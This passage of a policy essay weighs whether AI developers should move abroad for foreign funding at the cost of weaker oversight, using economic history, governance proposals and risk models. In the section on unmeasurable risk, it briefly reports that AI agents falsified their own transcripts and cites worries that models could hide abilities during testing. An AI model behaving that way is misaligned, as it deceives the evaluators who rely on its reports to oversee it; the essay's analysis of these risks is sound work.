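Economists have studied a similar question about pollution for decades. According to the pollution haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with lax ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

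Environmental rules can have small but real effects on trade and investment. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), estimated that a 1% rise in an American industry's pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.4% rise in net imports from Canada and a 0.2% rise from Mexico. Hanna (2010) found that tighter American air-quality rules led the multinationals they covered to increase foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. That increase did not go disproportionately to developing countries, and Canada was not a haven for polluters. Companies responded to the cost of rules at home, but they did not rush to the countries with the weakest regulation.

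AI developers may be easier to lure away, because a host can offer them capital worth far more than they would save on compliance. The pollution studies measure the effect of lighter rules alone, so they provide little evidence about an offer that also includes ten years of funding.

People sometimes go abroad specifically to escape oversight. In 2016 William Halford, an American university researcher, tested a live herpes vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, most of them Americans who flew in for the injections. Neither the US drug regulator nor an independent ethics board supervised the trial, and the island's health ministry said that nobody had told it about the work. Investors, including Peter Thiel, later put millions of dollars into his company. Journalists in the United States exposed the trial in 2017, some participants complained of side effects, and American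 officials opened an investigation. The trial had gone ahead without the checks it should have had, and the later scrutiny depended on participants and reporters in a country with a free press.

It is harder to establish whether states then lower their standards, since governments change their rules for many reasons. In one of the better studies, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) looked at labour standards in 135 countries. When standards fell in some countries, they tended to fall in others too, as one would expect if governments were competing for investment. The link was stronger for enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves. An AI race to the bottom might look similar, with governments keeping their safety laws but no longer sending inspectors.

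*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts some of this competition inside the European Union. Member states run "sandboxes", in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and the paper expects companies to seek out the ones that look less strict. It recommends that governments coordinate to prevent this.

One developer's departure will rarely make a government change its laws. In an example from Glover, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. By the same reasoning, if a hundred departures would lead a state to give up serious inspection,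 each developer that leaves bears part of the blame, even if no official can say which departure decided it.

Large markets can also pull standards up. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emission limits, and other American states later adopted them. When the European Union required phones to have a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere because making two versions wasn't worth the trouble. Companies do this when they want the customers and one standard is cheaper than several.

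That mechanism works best for things a customer or an inspector can check in the finished product. A European official can look at a phone's charging port anywhere, but can't so easily check how a developer trained a model in Abu Dhabi. A large market's rules are therefore better at protecting its own users than at replacing oversight of the laboratory.

### What happened when AI developers threatened to leave

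In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company went on to open an office in Dublin. The EU adopted the act in 2024, including rules for general-purpose models, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice that explains how to follow those rules.

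OpenAI had also lobbied over the text, and the final act was closer than earlier drafts to some of what it wanted. But much of that lobbying came before Altman's remark, so it isn't clear that the threat itself achieved anything. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats warnings like this as examples of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

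California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not exempt a company, since the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it focused on the largest models and could overlook dangers from smaller ones.

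A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and OpenAI promised the attorney general that it would stay in California. The warnings about SB 1047 may still have been true, since that stricter law never took effect. But lawmakers should be wary of such warnings because they are easy for a company to make.

Neither episode involved a foreign government offering a developer ten years of funding to relocate. The companies also badly wanted access to Europe's hundreds of millions of customers and to the people in California who build the models. A smaller country that tried to hold a developer to strict rules would have less to bargain with.

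### Pressure that no company can remove alone

By 2026 many people in the AI industry were saying openly that competition was stopping them from being careful. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" within a day of its publication on 28 July, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The full text is in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The signatories describe every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing it together. They include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders of several companies.

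Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which two people each do better by betraying the other, but if both do, both end up worse off than if neither had. The article also gives the main objection to slowing down, which is that China might take the lead if American companies slowed down alone.

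A developer could cite the statement in defence of a move, since even the developer's rivals admit that holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage. Amodei defended taking Gulf money in a similar way in his 2025 memo, after the industry had failed to agree on a limit. But the signatories responded to the same pressure by asking for a rule that would bind everyone, and a developer that thinks its own restraint is futile has good reason to want one too.

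So far they have only part of what they asked for. In a letter in early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pace among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

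A common rule also has to cover every serious competitor. If a developer moves to a state that has not agreed to one, its competitors have a new reason to fear being left behind, and negotiators have another government to persuade. That government will have just spent heavily on the project and will want it finished.

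## Can a project take its own safeguards with it?

Founders who admit that a move would weaken outside oversight can offer safeguards of their own. They might publish their models, keep foreign investors off the board, leave the model weights in their home country or sign a contract with independent evaluators. If such measures could replace the courts, reporters and regulators left behind, the third premise of the argument for moving could hold even if the project lost much of its outside oversight.

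A safeguard that a developer creates for itself lasts only as long as the developer wants it and the host tolerates it, unless someone else has the power to keep it in place. Four questions help to tell whether anyone does:

1. Who outside the project can observe whether it is keeping to the safeguard?
2. Who can enforce the safeguard if it isn't?
3. Can the host government override it?
4. Will it last once the project has spent the money and can no longer afford to leave?

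The table shows how six proposals fare on these tests if most of the staff have moved to a state that can silence the press and turn investigators away.

| Safeguard | Who can observe | Who can enforce | Can the host override it? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone, for published models | Nobody | It can forbid the next release but can't recall earlier ones | Only for models already published |
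| Investors without votes or board seats | Shareholders, and the public if the company is listed | Courts where the company is registered | Not directly, if the legal seat is elsewhere | Until the company needs more money |
| Legal seat and weights at home | Home regulators and courts | Home regulators and courts | Only by putting pressure on staff | While the company can afford to refuse the host |
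| Evaluation by contract | The evaluators | Courts or arbitrators abroad | Yes, by refusing them entry or records | Only if a breach still costs the company something |
| Published safety framework | Anyone can read it, but few can check it | Regulators in places that require one | Yes | Until the company rewrites it |
| Checks on where chips are | The chip supplier and its government | The supplier's government | It can block the checks, but the supplier will notice | While the project needs new chips |

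### Releasing the model openly

A developer that releases a model openly publishes its weights, and often its code, so that anyone can run it. Goertzel relied on this kind of openness when he argued that where his programmers worked mattered little. Researchers in other countries can test a published model for dangerous abilities without asking permission, and no government can take it back from everyone who has a copy.

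As in Goertzel's case, though, people who can study a model cannot stop the project from training the next one, and the host can withdraw its permission to publish. Outsiders also see only what the developer releases, and open weights would not have included the internal records that explained the Hugging Face break-in.

Releasing a powerful model's weights openly also lets anyone misuse it, a danger that hardly existed with Goertzel's unfinished system. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and run filters that catch some of what the refusals miss. Someone who has the weights can leave out the filters, as OpenAI did in its own hacking test, and remove most of the refusals with a little further training. If the developer discovers the danger after release, it can't recall the copies.

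Supporters of open release reply that defenders can also use the model to find holes in their own software. They also argue that it would be dangerous for a few companies or governments to have exclusive control of the best models. These arguments are good when the worst misuse would do limited harm, but weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because one attacker may need to succeed only once. A frontier developer that publishes its weights to guard against a bad host would also give them to everyone else who wants to misuse them.

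A developer could publish its test results and incident logs instead, and give the weights only to a few research groups in different countries. Outsiders would still see a lot, but the developer would decide what went into the logs.

### Investors without votes

A company can take a foreign government's money without giving the government a say by selling it shares with few or no votes and refusing it a board seat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, illustrates this with three classes of share that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company had 990 shares of the first class and ten of the last, the owners of those ten would have 91% of the votes, so a fund that bought the other 990 could supply nearly all the capital and still be outvoted every time.

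Investors will accept terms like these from a company they badly want to own. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in what AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) calls the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic (2026) announced that it received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before costs, and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Investors bought in even though, according to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

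An investor without votes keeps its other sources of power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says that Broadcom, already one of Anthropic's suppliers and financial backers, bought about $1 billion of the stock. Google bought about $10 billion, and the further financing that Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Both companies have commercial reasons to keep Anthropic healthy, but either could create difficulties for it without casting a vote. A host government that bought non-voting shares and also supplied the project's land, electricity and visas would have even more power.

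Keeping investors out also leaves more power with whoever is already in charge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Limits on investors protect a project from investor interference, but someone else still has to oversee the founders.

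### Leaving the seat and the weights at home

A developer that sends staff abroad can keep its company registration and its model weights under the home state's law. A court there can still order the company to produce records, and the host government can't get the weights just by seizing a building.

Chips need a model's weights in their memory to train or run it, so a developer that keeps the weights at home must keep most of the computing there too. It can instead send encrypted weights to a foreign data centre, where the chips decrypt them only inside a protected part of the hardware. This makes theft harder, but the host has physical possession of the machines and can spend years trying to break the protection.

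Staff in the host state are another weak point, because an official can order any engineer who is able to copy the weights to do so. To prevent this, the developer would have to let staff abroad use the model but not download it, and require approval for any larger change from people in the home state, who could refuse an order that their colleagues abroad could not.

This safeguard preserves oversight better than the other five because it leaves existing institutions in place instead of imitating them. But it means moving less of the project, and a host that is paying for the whole project may not accept a branch office. The founders with eight months of funding would have to ask for it before signing, while the host still needs their agreement.

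### Evaluators, frameworks and location checks

METR's investigators entered OpenAI by invitation. A contract could instead give evaluators the right to regular access to staff and logs, a say in which incidents they examine, and permission to publish without the developer's approval. Disputes could go to arbitrators in a neutral city. The developer could also deposit a large sum in a foreign bank, which it would forfeit if it shut the evaluators out.

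Most countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards, but their courts can refuse on grounds of public policy, and a host that considers the project a national asset might well raise that objection. The host can also keep the evaluators out. Losing the deposit would still hurt the developer, giving it a reason to resist the host, but ten years of state funding could make the loss easy to bear. A payment to the evaluators' chosen charity also would not reveal what the project was doing.

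A published safety framework is a weaker safeguard. It typically lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what the developer will do if it finds them, such as delay a release. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its framework. Where no such law applies, the developer can rewrite the framework whenever keeping to it becomes expensive.

Anthropic's recent conduct shows that such statements do little to settle how a company will act. Mowshowitz took its October 2026 filing to mean it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, it unilaterally delayed a training run. This was more cautious than its investors had reason to expect, but nothing would have stopped the company from being less cautious.

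Technical checks on chips depend less on anyone's good faith. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A reply that takes two milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server. Someone can make a chip look farther away by slowing the reply, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting its key and putting an impostor device closer to the server. If the chip stops replying, its supplier's government can hold back the next shipment, so these checks could support the conditions the US already puts on chip exports. They would help catch smugglers, but would not show whether a chip was being used for a hospital's scheduling software or a dangerous training run.

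### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described why a good deal with a host government may not stay good. His theory of the "obsolescing bargain" came from mining and oil. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company has the upper hand before it invests, because it can go to another country, so the host has to offer attractive terms. Once the company has built a mine or refinery, it can't easily move it, and the host gains leverage. Local people learn how to run the operation, the company sends visible profits home, and officials start to think that they are giving more than they get. Vernon summed up their attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in Eden, 2000, *The realist adjusts the sails*). The host may then raise taxes or take the whole business.

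Suppose a developer pays for its own one-gigawatt data centre in the host state. On Epoch AI's figures, it would cost $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If everything in it lasted five years, the developer would need to earn about $8.5 billion a year from the site to break even, ignoring interest. Before construction, it would reject any terms that left it with less than that.

Once the site is built, the developer has spent the $38 billion whether it stays or leaves. If the site earns $8.5 billion a year and costs $0.9 billion a year to run, the host could take up to about $7.6 billion a year in new taxes, rent or electricity charges before the developer would do better to leave. The developer could lower that figure if it could ship its chips elsewhere, but the host's customs officers would decide whether the chips left.

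The host's officials may ask the developer for something other than money, such as ending the evaluators' access or skipping a safety test. Agreeing would cost the developer almost nothing, while refusing might endanger a $38 billion site. A developer under that pressure would probably give up its safeguards before its profits. A safeguard's success in the first year may therefore be weak evidence that it will still work in the fifth.

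If the host pays for the building, a foreign developer renting space there has less of its own money at stake and can leave more easily. The Saudi state pays for Humain's buildings, according to AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf. But founders who move everything can be trapped even if they own no buildings. After five years, their staff may have homes and children in local schools, their system may run on the host's computers, and investors elsewhere may have lost interest.

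A company's bargain with a host government can end badly. In 1971 Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. President Salvador Allende's government deducted $774 million in past "excess profits" from the compensation and concluded that it therefore owed nothing for the largest mines.

Expecting trouble, Kennecott had agreed in the 1960s to sell Chile a 51% share of its mine for $80 million and lend the money back for an expansion. The Chilean state guaranteed the loan and Washington insured it, so a default would bring the US government into the dispute. Eden and colleagues cite Theodore Moran's finding that such alliances, in Chile and abroad, helped Kennecott recover nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had no local allies and received nothing at the time, but settled for about $253 million in 1974, after a military coup had removed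 Allende.

An AI developer could copy Kennecott by giving powerful outsiders a financial interest in its safeguards. For example, the developer's loans from foreign banks could fall due if evaluators lost access to the site. The host would then have to consider the banks and their governments before interfering. Investment treaties are another form of protection, but Eden reports that by 1998 Vernon considered them fragile and easy to breach. In any case, such treaties protect the investor's property, and a host can respect that while closing the project to outsiders.

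Scholars have found that many bargains do not obsolesce. Kobrin tested the theory in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power did affect the outcomes, but in manufacturing it did not inherently shift towards the host country, as researchers had found it did in mining and oil. A factory often needs new technology from its parent company, so a government that seizes it may soon own an outdated one. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, whose bargaining position improved after they arrived because local businesses came to depend on them.

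A data centre has some features of each. Nobody can move the buildings or the grid connection, but the chips age within years, and the host will want the developer's next model. A company can also withhold new investment after a shock. The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom* reported that decisions on new AI projects in the region were pausing a few months into the war with Iran. A leading developer that keeps improving its models is therefore in a better position than a copper company was. But the host's need for the next model protects the developer's income much more than its safeguards, because the host can get the model without the evaluators.

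### Open global investment

Developers would not need to rely on portable safeguards if they could raise enough money worldwide while staying under a government able to oversee them. Bostrom's "open global investment" model is meant to allow this. One or more companies would develop AGI as ordinary corporations under the rules of their home country, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares.

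In his fullest example, a single American company sells shares worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Shares with extra votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government could block unsafe products or stop development until the company met its standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

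Bostrom wants those promises to be hard to break. Besides laws and treaties, he suggests placing some data centres and model weights abroad, so that the US government could not seize everything at once. Another idea is a shared kill switch, for which several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres. The data centres would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the machines.

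A developer that put computers in a country with weak oversight could use this device to constrain the new host. If the home state and several others held the keys, the host could not keep the data centre running against their wishes without defeating the hardware. In theory, this meets the tests of enforcement and override better than any contract. But the states holding the keys would have to know something was wrong before they used them, and the host could run stolen weights on other machines.

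Anthropic's November share sales showed that a leading developer can raise money on this scale without moving. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) records that the company is still a Delaware corporation with its main offices in San Francisco. Bostrom describes his model as close to the status quo, and he is right about how the leading companies are funded.

It would do much less for the founders with eight months of funding. Public investors seldom buy shares in a company with no revenue and an unproven design, and allowing foreigners to invest does not mean they will. In the version with a single national champion, the government might hinder rivals or help the champion buy them, which would leave the founders worse off than they are now.

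Readers raised further objections when a revised version, *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), appeared on LessWrong that August. One thought foreign governments could no longer trust any American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom answered that international investors were still buying American assets, and that confidence in property law might outlast confidence in other promises. The Anthropic sale supports his point about investors, though people buying shares for profit may not be relying on a promise against nationalisation.

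Another reader pointed out that China has weaker property rights and more party interference in companies. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but wouldn't make it less desirable. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is little help to a developer choosing a host, who needs to know how likely the host is to keep its promises.

The same problem affects what Bostrom calls the "dual veto", under which a risky system would need approval from both the company and its host government. The dual veto gives real protection where the company can refuse the government and win in court. If the host pays for everything and controls the courts, the company loses its veto as soon as the host objects.

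Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, objected that the model would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who had increased the danger from AI. He had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he did not want to contribute to that danger. Bostrom responded that the founders and investors had acted under the existing rules and that governments could tax very large gains more heavily. This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about incentives, since the next founders will see that people who increased the danger became rich.

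Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, makes a more basic objection in *AGI and World Government*. It points out that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power or has tested whether it can. A chief executive with an obedient AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. Wide share ownership would not help much then, because shareholders rely on courts and officials to enforce their votes.

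Some of Bostrom's options would also weaken oversight. He suggests that a company could list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to minimise regulation and disclosure if American listing rules proved too burdensome. That would be regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense. Placing model weights in several countries to deter seizure would create more copies that could be stolen. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, notes that critics see no way for Bostrom's investment model to lead to a pause in AI development. He accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI would need a different proposal.

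### An international project

Forethought has also proposed putting AGI development under several governments. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network from the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, four countries that the chip industry depends on.

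Members would pay for the project by buying equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and later members, including companies, could buy another 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Only governments would vote. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and at least six of the nine founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone.

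The project would hire existing companies to build the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Half the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and all the founders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. These safeguards offer far stronger protection against a single host than a lone developer could negotiate.

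A company hired by the project would have plenty of money and no reason to move. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project. If the founders with eight months of funding took their design to a country that refused to join, the members would shut that country out of trade in AI. The plan would therefore remove much of the incentive to relocate, but partly by closing independent projects.

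Forethought presents the proposal as tentative and lists several dangers. An organisation run by many governments could be slow or incompetent, more participants could mean more spies, and a monopoly on AGI could concentrate power instead of restraining it. Most of the world's people would have little say in a project run by nine rich countries. The United States would also have to want it, which Forethought thinks is more likely if American leaders come to believe AI is about to improve extremely fast.

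An organisation like Intelsat would also take too long to set up. The LessWrong summary estimates that governments would need years, compared with months for open global investment, and by the time they finished, the founders would have closed their company or moved. A home state that wanted to keep them could act sooner by buying shares in the company or offering it subsidies and tax breaks, all of which Bostrom mentions as options for governments. For a small team, these would require a budget decision instead of a treaty.

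## How large must the benefit be to outweigh the lost oversight?

Founders whose safeguards would only partly survive a move can still argue that the benefit makes up for the loss. They usually mean a better chance that a careful project will build AGI before a careless one does. A simple comparison shows how large that benefit must be.

Let *s* be the chance that the project is the first to build AGI (in the race model, *s* stood for a level of safety). Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if the project is first, and *q* the chance of one if a rival is first. Then:

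total risk = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real project.

| Case | *s* | *r* | *q* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 10% | 10% | 20% | 19.0% |
| Moving, with a small loss of safety | 20% | 12% | 20% | 18.4% |
| Moving, with a large loss of safety | 20% | 17% | 20% | 19.4% |
| Moving, with a small loss of safety, while rivals cut corners | 20% | 12% | 21% | 19.2% |

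At home, the project accounts for 1 percentage point of risk (10% × 10%) and its rivals for 18 (90% × 20%). The move doubles the project's chance of being first but weakens its oversight. If *r* rises only to 12%, the total risk still falls, because the project's chance of being first grows by ten points at the expense of more dangerous rivals. The move does harm if *r* rises to 17%, or if *r* rises only to 12% but rivals cut corners to keep up and *q* rises by one point.

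With *q* at 20%, the move breaks even when *r* is 15%. At home the project is ten points safer than its rivals, and a project that doubles its chance of being first can afford to lose half of that margin. The same reasoning gives the chance of being first that the project would need after the move:

| *r* after the move | Chance of being first needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 12% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 20% |
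| 17% | 33% |
| 19% | 100% |
| 20% or more | No chance is high enough |

The benefit needed to justify the move grows slowly at first and then very steeply as more oversight is lost. If the developer is no safer than its rivals after moving, no amount of funding from the host can justify the move on these grounds.

Small changes in *q* matter even more, because rivals still have an 80% chance of being first. With *r* at 12%, the move stops helping once *q* passes 20.75%. Because *q* is an average over all the rivals, it can rise even if no company changes its behaviour. Suppose one rival is as careful as the project was at home, with a 10% chance of being first and a 10% risk. For *q* to be 20%, the other rivals must then have an average risk of 21.25%. If the project takes all its extra probability from the careful rival, the total risk rises to 19.4%. A developer that expects to get ahead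 by moving should therefore consider which rivals it would overtake.

If the founders with eight months of funding would otherwise close, staying at home gives them no chance of being first, and the total risk is 20%. If the foreign money gives them a 1% chance and *r* is 17%, the total falls to 19.97%. The move then helps, but a rise in *q* of 0.03 points would cancel the gain. A small project's effect on its rivals can easily matter more than its own safety, and in the race model an extra team could raise the danger a great deal.

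### Inputs nobody can measure

Outsiders can make a rough guess at *s* by comparing companies' models and computing capacity. They have much less evidence for *r* and *q*, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that almost all real decisions involve uncertainty like this, and that treating the probabilities as known is a choice to simplify.

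Surveys don't settle how large the risk from AI is. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and half of those who answered put it at 5% or more. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports a higher estimate from Dario Amodei, who put the risk between 10% and 25% in 2023.

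Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, also doubts that a developer can measure *r* by testing its models. He argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and that a clever enough model might hide its abilities during the tests. Staff also have to run a model to test it, and it may already be dangerous to them by then. The concern about hidden abilities has become harder to dismiss since investigators found that OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their own transcripts.

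Nielsen (2025) argues that much of the danger comes from the power a superintelligent system would give people, even if it never escaped their control. If he is right, *r* depends heavily on who can use the system, and a developer can't estimate *r* without predicting what the host government would do.

People can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still agree on whether the move helps. Someone who thinks every risk in the first table is ten times too high gets 1.9% if the project stays at home and 1.84% if it moves with the small loss of safety, so they still conclude that the move helps. The result depends on how the project's risk compares with its rivals' and how much that changes when the project moves. However, a developer is least impartial when judging these two things.

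### A developer's estimate of its own risk

Suppose five developers each get an offer to move, and the true value of *r* is 17% for each, so every move would do harm. Each makes an honest, unbiased estimate of *r* with a typical error of four percentage points, and moves if the estimate is below 15%. Each then has a 31% chance of moving by mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 84%.

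This is a case of the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows their own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best, even if all of them want only the common good. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) relates this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that accepts an offer after several careful companies have refused it should likewise suspect its own estimate.

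To counter this, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disagrees. A group that acts only when everyone approves will also miss good opportunities. But this drawback is smaller when a mistake would be irreversible and a delay would not, as is often true of moving an AI project.

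Real developers also have reasons to guess low. They stand to gain money and prestige, and they have usually spent years persuading investors and staff that they are the careful ones. Häggström suggests that AI companies keep going partly because each thinks humanity will be better off if it gets there first, and partly because of a "we can handle it" culture. He admits he is speculating about motives, but the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports his view.

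One remedy is to have people who would not profit from the move estimate *r* as well. If the founders put it at 12% and independent experts put it at 18%, the average is 15%, and the benefit in the example disappears. The founders should ask for these estimates before they move, because outside estimates become less reliable once evaluators, reporters and former employees can no longer see inside the project. Weaker oversight probably raises *r* and also makes it harder to estimate.

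### Is earlier AGI a benefit in itself?

The comparison so far counts only the chance of catastrophe. A developer might add that AGI could cure diseases and end poverty, so the world would gain if the money brought it sooner, even if a rival would have built it just as safely. How much weight this benefit should get depends on whose interests one includes.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts everyone who might ever live. He imagines a civilisation that settles our local group of galaxy clusters, with room for about ten billion people around each of about ten trillion stars. Each second of delay then loses more than ten trillion possible lives, even without counting minds that run on computers. He still argues that speed matters less than avoiding an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and so lose the whole future instead of a small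 part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes at most about one per cent of the time available. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

At that exchange rate, moving with *r* at 17%, which adds 0.4 points to the total risk, is as bad as delaying AGI by four million years. No amount of funding could save that much time. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's premises should therefore ignore the project's speed except where it affects who builds AGI first. But the premises are demanding, since accepting them means giving possible people in the far future the same weight as people now alive, and assuming that a civilisation would use those resources to support lives worth living.

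Even someone who cares about humanity's survival above all may have a reason to hurry, because other dangers, such as engineered diseases, continue while we wait for AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the single large risk of deploying AGI. Binder was surprised at how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, which is another reason for outsiders not to rely on the founders' judgement.

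If only people now alive count, the balance shifts much further towards speed. Bostrom made this point in 2003, since existing people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works it out in detail. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, because 170,000 people die every day while the world waits. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching if:

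(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%, but that figure applies only to a choice between now and never. When waiting can make the system safer, Bostrom often recommends waiting. For example, in his basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

His formula also gives a trade-off between time and risk that we can compare with the one from 2003. About 2.5% of the people alive die in each year of waiting. If the risk of catastrophe is 19%, each of them loses an 81% chance of a very long life. Bringing AGI forward by a year therefore justifies about two percentage points of extra risk, which makes one point equivalent to about six months. The 2003 figure was ten million years. The two figures differ by a factor of about twenty million, mostly because they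 are based on different groups of people.

At the newer rate, moving with *r* at 17% would be worth it if it brought AGI forward for the world by about two and a half months. A developer should not assume its own funding will do that, because changing one company's schedule may move the overall date by only days, as the forecasts of Anthropic's six-week delay suggested.

The results also depend heavily on what success would bring. If superintelligence lengthened people's remaining lives by 20 years instead of 1,360, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would drop from 97% to 33%, and accepting one more point of risk would have to bring the launch forward by nearly three years. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by only 1% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one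 before it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its moral starting point more than to its arithmetic. One pointed out that existing people care about the future, and that most politicians would be horrified by the idea of humanity dying out even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Another said that many people would make some personal sacrifice so that their children could grow up. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one serious view, and that governments do much more for current citizens than for all the people who might ever exist. Government budgets probably do favor current citizens, but that doesn't show that voters would accept a double-digit risk of extinction for a chance at longer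 lives.

Bostrom recommends moving quickly only until AGI is possible, then pausing before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Researchers will learn most about AGI's safety once they can test the finished system, and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years. He adds that tests are worth little unless decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

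This makes it awkward for a developer to use Bostrom's argument to justify a move. Foreign money speeds up the first stage, but the project may have to stop in the second, when the host has paid for years of work and finally has something to use. The developer would be giving up outside checks for speed in the first stage, when Bostrom thinks safety research is less productive.

### Imposing risk on people who have no say

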